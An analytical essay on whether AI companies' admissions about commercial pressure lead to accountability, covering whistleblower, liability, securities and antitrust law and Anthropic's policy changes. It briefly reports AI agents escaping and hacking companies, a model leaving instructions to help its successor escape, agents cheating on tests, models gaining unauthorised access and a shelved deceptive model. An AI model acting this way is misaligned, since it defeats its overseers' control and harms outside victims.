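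New York City's council had more success getting answers from the companies. Its speaker, Julie Menin, invited Coxon and other former lab researchers to a hearing on 5 October, alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come after her office warned it could subpoena them. The council did subpoena SpaceX's AI unit, which hadn't replied.

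This comes much closer to Bovens's idea of accountability than the response in Congress does. The companies had to send someone to face questions, with their own former staff in the room, and the council was considering bills to let injured people sue developers and to require outside validation of some systems. But a city can regulate only what happens within its borders, and the four companies could choose their representatives, and none sent its chief executive.

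### What whistleblower law covers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI employees the most specific protection. It bars companies that train the largest models from punishing covered employees who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These companies also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest of these developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

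The act covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or act. SB 53 would therefore not have protected Coxon's posts on X. It also wouldn't protect general statements about incentives, because these identify no specific danger. The law encourages detailed reports to bodies that can investigate them. Such reports are more useful to a forum than most public admissions, but they don't inform the public.

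US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report dangers and security weaknesses as well as broken laws, which addresses the main complaint in the Right to Warn letter. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to court. As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have become law.

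Anthropic's stock market listing gave its employees some extra protection in the meantime. The shares began trading on 19 November, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company may not retaliate against employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders. An engineer who thought Anthropic had misled investors about its safeguards could now tell a supervisor, a member of Congress or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, and sue if fired for it. Because the protection depends on harm to investors, an engineer who thought the prospectus was accurate but the safeguards were dangerous would need some other law.

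Paying whistleblowers may matter as much as protecting them. The SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases, and one of the New York City bills would give people who report AI companies a share of the fines.

### What legislators quote

Critics can quickly put an admission to a new use. Five days after Olah spoke at the Vatican, Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School published an opinion article (Wagman, 2026). She put his line about incentives that conflict with doing right next to Amodei's remark that AI companies are themselves "the next tier of risk". She wrote that when Silicon Valley and the Holy See agree, "it is worth asking what they ...".

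Olah had asked for critics, and Wagman used his words to ask what governments were missing. Her argument is persuasive because companies seldom volunteer reasons to distrust them, and a legislator can use it without technical knowledge. But it doesn't show which rule to write, and a company can accept the whole argument while opposing a given bill.

Legislators have mostly quoted insiders on the dangers of AI rather than on bad incentives. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said that even the people who build AI "admit that it could threaten the future of humanity". In November, Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their newest models could not be released safely. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected the senators' responses. Mark Kelly said that people inside the companies were "sounding the alarm", and he called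 for independent examiners there.

These senators cited warnings about the technology, but an admission about incentives would make Kelly's proposal easier to defend. Danger alone might justify more safety research, which the labs could do themselves, but commercial pressure explains why someone else should check the results.

The more formal documents relied on incidents. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their AI agents had escaped and hacked other companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They also asked OpenAI whether a model had left instructions to help the next one escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). The Democrats wanted the chief executives to testify under oath, but as the minority party they needed the Republican Speaker to arrange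 it.

On 3 September, five days before Coxon's announcement, the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California appealed jointly to the labs. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) cited agents that cheated on tests and hacked real companies, and quoted no insider. The sponsors asked the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The request is slightly odd because the labs had just asked the government to help them do the same thing.

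Legislators quote insiders in their speeches and cite incidents in their letters, probably for two reasons. A company can call an insider's fears exaggerated, but it can't easily say that about a break-in it has already disclosed. Incidents also give legislators dates and victims to ask about.

Some critics thought Congress was paying the insiders too much attention. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the companies might want a slowdown because they were spending so heavily, and that legislators could use existing laws instead of panicking. If they are right about the motive, the companies' appeals could lead legislators to solve the companies' spending problem for them, but the existing laws would be available whatever the motive.

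### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration now uses "super intelligence" for all AI.) The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord's commitments as voluntary in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December the White House set deadlines for these promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Missing a deadline would not break the law, but falsely claiming to have met one could get a company into legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims and investors in a listed company can sue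 over them.

Insiders' statements probably did not persuade the president by themselves. Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that in mid-September he was still largely dismissing worries about AI as fearmongering. His administration had also been intervening for reasons of its own. Nolan's article on the July statement describes two months of restrictions on new models, including a several-week suspension of two Anthropic models under export controls. The companies signed five weeks before the midterm elections.

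The leaders' statements may explain more about the form the accord took. On 12 September, Amodei had published his essay on pacing, in which he offered to admit outside evaluators, and the heads of the other leading labs had endorsed it the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. An accord in which companies hire their own auditors fits that account. On this evidence, the incidents and the government's security worries better explain why Washington acted, while the companies' statements made a voluntary deal easier to reach.

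### Using a company's words against it

Courts generally exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true, because nobody can cross-examine the speaker. But American federal courts don't let a party use this rule to keep out its own words. For a company, these include statements it authorised or adopted, and statements by current employees about matters within their jobs.

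Anthropic posted Olah's address on its website, so the company would have trouble keeping the text out of a trial where it was relevant. Coxon's posts would be harder for a plaintiff to use. If he had already left when he wrote them, the plaintiff would probably need to call him as a witness, and Anthropic's lawyers could question him about not having seen anyone cut corners. Hubinger's reply might be more useful to the plaintiff than the resignation that prompted it, because he still worked at Anthropic and was writing about his own field.

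Even after a court admits an insider's statement as evidence, the plaintiff in a *negligence* case must still show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Insiders' statements can help show foreseeability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). If an OpenAI model later escaped its controls and injured somebody, the company would struggle to argue that it had never considered that possibility.

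American judges sometimes decide what counts as reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose that a lab switches off its biological weapons classifiers to save $100 million a year, and that this adds 0.5 percentage points to the annual chance of an attack causing $50 billion in damage. The expected loss is 0.005 × $50 billion, or $250 million, so the lab was negligent. If the added chance is only 0.1 points, the expected loss is $50 million and the lab was not.

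Those numbers are invented, but Amodei has said what share of running costs the classifiers account for, which would help a plaintiff estimate *B*. He also predicted that companies would be tempted to drop the classifiers, so a lab that did so couldn't claim to be surprised by the danger or the temptation. Olah's remark that incentives can conflict with doing right would help much less, because the plaintiff would still have to connect those incentives to a particular decision and that decision to the injury. Experts for each side would also dispute *P*.

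Warnings can also help the defendant. If customers sue a company for failing to warn them about a danger, it can cite years of speeches in which its leaders warned about that danger.

The law protects some good behaviour from being used in this way. When a company adds a safeguard after an accident, a plaintiff generally can't use the change to prove earlier negligence, because allowing this would discourage repairs. Company lawyers know that no similar rule protects an executive who speaks frankly about commercial pressure.

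### Insiders' words in cases against OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. He could point to OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which described its purpose as benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Former board members testified that Altman had misled them. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026.

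Some of the frankest evidence about money was private until the litigation made it public. In notes from 2017, Greg Brockman asked himself what it would take to reach a fortune of $1 billion. Courts can compel a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath, so a lawsuit can reveal far more about incentives than any speech, even when the plaintiff loses.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They allege that the company cut months of planned safety testing to about a week so that it could launch a model before a Google event, and their complaint draws on employees' accounts of the rushed testing. Those accounts link a competitor to a shortened test of a particular product, which makes them far more useful to a plaintiff than a statement about the whole industry. The family would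 still need to prove that the missing tests would have made a difference.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that its directors may weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct alongside profits. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue if they think the directors have ignored this balance. Once the company is listed, they need only $2 million worth of shares if that is less, which is about 24,100 shares at Anthropic's offering price of $83. Members of the public who would be harmed by a reckless release can't use this provision, whatever the company has admitted.

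OpenAI's mission depends on a foundation that appoints the company's directors and has a committee that can veto safety decisions. Fortune (2026) described a paper whose author doubts that the foundation and its committee are any more constrained than the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023. An admission about profit is of limited use when only shareholders, or a board protected by the company's own structure, have standing to act on it.

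### When a warning protects the company

Securities law can protect a company that admits things may go wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a *safe harbour* for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. Investors generally can't sue over a forecast that proves false if the company labelled it as a forecast and included "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make it wrong. These warnings must be specific, so a general remark that the future is uncertain isn't enough.

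The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it for the S-1 it filed in October. Judges had already developed a similar principle, *bespeaks caution*, which companies can still use in an offering. Under it, a sufficiently specific warning can protect a company from liability for an optimistic forecast. Once Anthropic is listed, its later forecasts can qualify for the safe harbour.

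Neither protects a false statement about the present or the past. Facebook, for example, warned investors that people might misuse its users' data. Shareholders argued that it already knew the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so, and in 2023 a federal appeals court let their claim go ahead. A company that writes "competition may lead us to shorten safety tests" could face a similar claim if it has already shortened one.

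Anthropic seems to have drafted its filing with this in mind. It told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The law's most encouraging effect on candour is that companies that stand to lose from a purely hypothetical warning have to say what has already happened.

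The filing also discloses conflicts of interest. Mills reported in October that Anthropic says its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures. According to Nolan, the company also warns that its models do a growing share of its safety research, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline". An Associated Press analysis published by ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), concluded that the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on that promise just as it faces new pressure to deliver profits.

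Anthropic's business relationships are more revealing than its general warnings. Bercea's summary of the final prospectus lists at least $121.3 billion of computing from Google through 2033 and up to $120.5 billion from SpaceX's AI subsidiary. Both suppliers also build models that compete with Anthropic's, and Google was buying about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic's seven founders were selling shares worth nearly $2 billion at the offering price. These details let outsiders ask precise questions, such as whether Anthropic would report a safety failure at a rival that supplies its computing, and whether it could afford a long delay with about $900.9 billion of committed spending.

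The same admission might help an injured member of the public sue a company and help the company defend itself against an investor. The investor chose to buy after reading the warning, while the member of the public had no such choice. If a model causes a disaster, Anthropic's lawyers may argue in an investor's lawsuit that the risks were widely known, and in an injured person's lawsuit that nobody could have foreseen this particular disaster.

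### The antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI subsidiary. They alleged that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Customers could be harmed if four rivals agree to improve their products more slowly.

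The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but rivals may hold the same opinion. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts that point to an actual agreement, because competitors often behave alike for independent reasons. The subscribers can cite the events of 12 September, when, by Berkowitz's account, Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m., Musk declared him right an hour later, Altman agreed by 12:30 and Hassabis gave his support at 7 p.m. The companies can reply that praising an essay commits nobody to anything, and that the essay's details still needed working out.

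Admitting that competition damages safety may not help AI labs in an antitrust case. An engineering society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 because it thought Congress had already decided in favour of competition. If the labs had agreed to slow down, a judge might read Hassabis's talk of a prisoners' dilemma as an explanation of their motive rather than an excuse.

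The leaders disagreed about how much of an obstacle antitrust law was. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before working on safety. They may have had different measures in mind, since one lab can test its models for longer without anyone's permission, but a joint limit on the speed of progress is much closer to what the law forbids. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

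The suit probably affects what leaders say. A careful lawyer would leave "we face commercial pressure" alone but strike out "we will slow down if our rivals do", because it sounds like an offer. Unfortunately, the second statement is more informative, since outsiders can learn from it what the company would do and under what condition. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic still wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry, so the company was still speaking on this point in late October despite the suit. Amodei published another essay on pacing at the end of November. However, nobody outside the labs can count the remarks that lawyers removed, and a researcher without a legal department may be easier to frighten than a chief executive.

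Leaders can say these things more safely when they petition the government. Under the *Noerr-Pennington doctrine*, competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. *Pacing the Frontier* took roughly that form, since its signatories asked Washington to act and made no promises to one another. If the suit makes companies more cautious, they have a reason to move their franker statements from essays and posts on X to petitions and testimony, where legislators can ask what they mean.

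## What AI companies did after their admissions

If admissions strengthen accountability, companies should make better decisions after them. Anthropic's record is the fullest, and it is mixed. In January 2026 Amodei warned that competition would make it harder to concentrate on safety, and four weeks later the company withdrew a promise to pause its work. In September he wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and over the next eleven weeks the company gave outside evaluators access and delayed its next model.

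### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. The original 2023 version relied on conditional promises. For example, if a model became able to help someone build a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

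Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) explained that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might never manage some of the safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers.

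The policy argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. RogerDearnaley, commenting on a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, later illustrated this with numbers. If AI has roughly an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic builds it quickly, and only 60% when a rival does, stopping alone is a bad bet. The argument depends entirely on the gap between those two figures, and the leaders of every lab can persuade themselves that AI is more likely to turn out well if they build it.

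Hassabis described the same dilemma as a reason for governments to step in, but Anthropic used it as a reason to promise less, while acknowledging that the situation "has not yet arisen". This is some of the best evidence for the hypothesis that admissions weaken accountability, because Anthropic used a pressure it had admitted to justify giving way to it.

To its credit, Anthropic explained the change in public and rejected the option of keeping the old promise on paper while defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It also kept its commitment to classifiers, the safeguard that Amodei had worried about in January. The new policy requires them to be at least as robust as the company's first ones, whatever other companies do.

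Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with published safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It can also rewrite the policy at any time. A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. Some may have been improvements, but no outside forum could refuse any of them.

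### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates models itself and has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from this argument, but its point about timing is good.

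Anthropic acted on this commitment quickly. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). On 15 October Anthropic said it had started giving access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR had six people at Anthropic, and the company could not veto what they published, Boero reported (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

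METR published two assessments on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This public disagreement from an evaluator working on site at Anthropic gave outsiders a kind of information that no speech had provided.

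The other assessment concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had no veto but had the right to remove non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say so, and could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

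Anthropic said the missing details could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason to withhold them, since publishing them might speed up a race that people were trying to slow down. But the public can't check much of METR's reasoning without them. Respondents to the survey by Barrios and colleagues were especially wary of research that a company could review, so many readers would probably discount METR's findings too.

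### Whether METR can check Anthropic

A month before METR's access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not serve as one. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from AI labs but accepts free use of their models for research, and this access can be worth millions of dollars.

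Gyges reports that Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, once financed the organisation that METR split off from. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties are a reason to doubt METR's independence. Gyges also accuses Amodei of a "malicious lie" meant to sabotage regulation, which is much more than the evidence supports, because the ties don't show what Amodei intended.

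Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also sceptical, though he believes Amodei means what he says. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that such monitoring doesn't work without the threat of severe fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Similar salaries would have to come from people with a stake in the company, but evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside its staff would eventually apply for jobs there.

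Karpf cites as a precedent Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Andersen also earned consulting fees from Enron. Accenture had formed a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help large companies use Claude, so it too has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it evaluates. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, though Andersen also had clients other than Enron.

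METR's November assessments weaken the claim that METR is already captured. They don't refute Karpf's argument, because capture happens over years, as people change jobs and contracts come up for renewal. The critics are right about power, because METR can question Anthropic and publish a judgement, but the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes the result. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

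### The delay, the pause and the 14-day wait

On 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced three more steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Finally, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

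Anthropic wanted the six-week training delay mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that thieves would need to copy it, and to improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

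Under StanislavKrym's post, a reader, Archimedes, asked whether anyone could tell the pause apart from "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and been about to spend its computing power on the later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone inside the company would blow the whistle. METR's staff could also settle the question if Anthropic showed them its schedule from before the decision. And since Anthropic is now a listed company, investors who lost money by relying on a false announcement could sue.

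Investors didn't seem to expect the delay to do the company much harm. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that the shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, in early trading on the day of the news. One morning's price is poor evidence, however.

#### Two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo runs, estimated how much these steps would slow AI down. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the results, which are medians of very wide ranges.

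| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout AI's takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for the law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The same group estimates from its modelling that the six-week training delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and researchers can apply what they learn to the postponed run when it starts in January.

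The estimate measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. It leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks, which was the stated purpose of the delay. If better security stops someone from stealing the model, the benefit could be large even if the model arrives on nearly the same date. The estimate also omits what Anthropic loses by delaying, which is what matters for judging the company's sincerity, and whether rivals will copy the delay or use it to get ahead.

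Still, a slowdown of two or three days is short for an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he had read Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down to 50 km/h. In Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he revised that to 85 km/h. Even over six more generations of Claude, waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks. Lifland views the 14-day wait more favorably, partly because it will give the company some practice at waiting.

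### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

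Shelving a nearly finished model gives up sales that a competitor can take, so it is a much costlier signal than Altman's remark in April that AI "makes people do crazy things". It also shows that a lab can resist a commercial temptation without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided that the next model had passed. A company might also shelve a model that strays from its instructions to avoid customer complaints. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, but much weaker evidence that anyone outside OpenAI could have stopped this one.

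Less is on record about Google DeepMind and Meta. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, both gave METR access to their most capable internal models between mid-February and mid-March 2026, for a pilot study of whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their makers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Google took part three months before Hassabis spoke at Stanford of a prisoners' dilemma. Meta took part although its leaders have made no well-known admission about their incentives, so a company can evidently give an evaluator access without first making such an admission.

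| Company and date (2026) | What its leaders admitted | What it promised or did | Who can check | Who can punish a breach | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January–February | The race makes it harder to focus on safety | Replaced the promise to pause with non-binding goals | Reviewers and readers of its risk reports | Nobody directly | Four further revisions by July |
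| Anthropic, September | Commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom | Embedded evaluators | METR and Accenture | Nobody; Anthropic can end the access | METR has published two assessments, one heavily redacted |
| Anthropic, November | The race to the bottom is "very real" | Training delay, release pause, 14-day wait | METR, if it sees the records | Investors, if the announcement was false | Delay due to last until at least January |
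| OpenAI, April–November | The contest for AI "makes people do crazy things" | Held a model to its own alignment standard | Mainly OpenAI | Nobody directly | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, GPT-6.2 Astra released |
| Google DeepMind, June–September | Labs are in a prisoners' dilemma | Outside auditor, under the White House accord | The auditor, once hired | Nobody directly | Auditor due by 31 December |
| Meta, September | No prominent admission | Outside auditor, under the same accord | The auditor, once hired | Nobody directly | Auditor due by 31 December |

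AI companies face almost no punishment, with one partial exception. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic meets that requirement through a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law doesn't make every promise in that policy enforceable. A $1 million fine would also be very small for a company that began trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

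### Lobbying

When a company admits to bad incentives and then fights the rules that would restrain them, its opposition shows outsiders how seriously to take the admission. Much of the public record on lobbying predates the 2026 admissions, so it serves mainly as a baseline.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to support overriding state laws on frontier AI. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed.

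Political spending has followed a similar pattern. Greg Brockman of OpenAI personally backed Leading the Future, a political fund that opened in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Meta started its own fund for state elections in September 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI regulation.

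Of the four companies, Anthropic has therefore taken the position most consistent with its leaders' admissions. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the company had helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and promised substantial financial backing for its own proposal, which would let the government block dangerous models. The other three companies could make their leaders' recent statements more credible by supporting a bill that gives the government similar powers when Congress returns in January.

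### Who gains from Anthropic's proposals

Karpf would not give Anthropic much credit for this. He thinks Amodei has consistently asked for regulation that gives his company an advantage, such as a law requiring everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals if they ever get in its way, and the February change to its scaling policy suggests this worry is fair. He would prefer existing agencies to use the powers they have, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could be much more aggressive.

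He also thought Amodei's concern was real but secondary to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Two months later Anthropic went public on schedule, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI would face pressure to keep releasing better models to justify their valuations. Going public therefore added to the commercial pressure that Anthropic's leaders were warning about that same autumn.

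Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a successful company can improve the whole industry through a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, which is some evidence for a race to the top.

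He also admits that the method works best for whichever company is in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the method's harm therefore outweighs its benefit, because Anthropic draws its rivals into both races at once, and he considers its idea of the top "woefully inadequate". Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic adopted similar reasoning ten months later.

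Another reply to Karpf is that Anthropic's commitments cost money. A delayed model earns nothing until it is released, and Amodei writes that the company has given up revenue or part of its lead "at many points". Mowshowitz, who has followed these decisions closely, finds that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Anthropic's $1 billion for evaluation is also only about 0.1% of the $900.9 billion it has committed to spend overall.

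The call for binding law is the best of the replies, because it concedes Karpf's main point. In November, Amodei proposed a law requiring every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators, so that no company could remove them. He wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress. He also wants injured people to keep their right to sue, and says that complying with a safety law should not by itself protect a company from liability. It is hard to see how these liability rules would favour Anthropic, one of the richest targets for lawsuits in the industry. In February, the company had also suggested sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens, which a company trying to shut them out would be unlikely to propose.

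But a company risks little by asking for a strict law when nobody is about to pass one. When Amodei published his June proposals, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that they went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. It will be much more informative to see whether Anthropic's lobbyists ask for stronger or weaker wording when a bill with real penalties is close to passing.

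### Did the admissions cause any of this?

Comparing a company's conduct before and after an admission cannot show whether admissions increase or reduce accountability. Anthropic loosened a promise after Amodei made an admission in January, but accepted new constraints after he made another in September. Anyone who looked at only one of these cases would reach a confident conclusion that the other contradicts.

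Other events could explain both the admissions and what companies did afterwards. The Hugging Face incident alarmed the labs in July, and it could have led Amodei to write his essay and OpenAI to test its next model more strictly. An admission may also result from a decision the company has already made. For example, a chief executive who has decided to give evaluators access may write an essay to announce it. Companies also publicise delayed launches but rarely shortened tests, so the public record makes their conduct look better than it is.

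It would help to compare a lab that made an admission with one that didn't, over the same period. Suppose that the first lab tested its models for 30 days before release in the months before its admission and for 40 days afterwards, while the silent lab went from 32 days to 39. The first lab added 10 days and the silent one added 7, so the admission might explain the remaining 3:

(40 − 30) − (39 − 32) = 3

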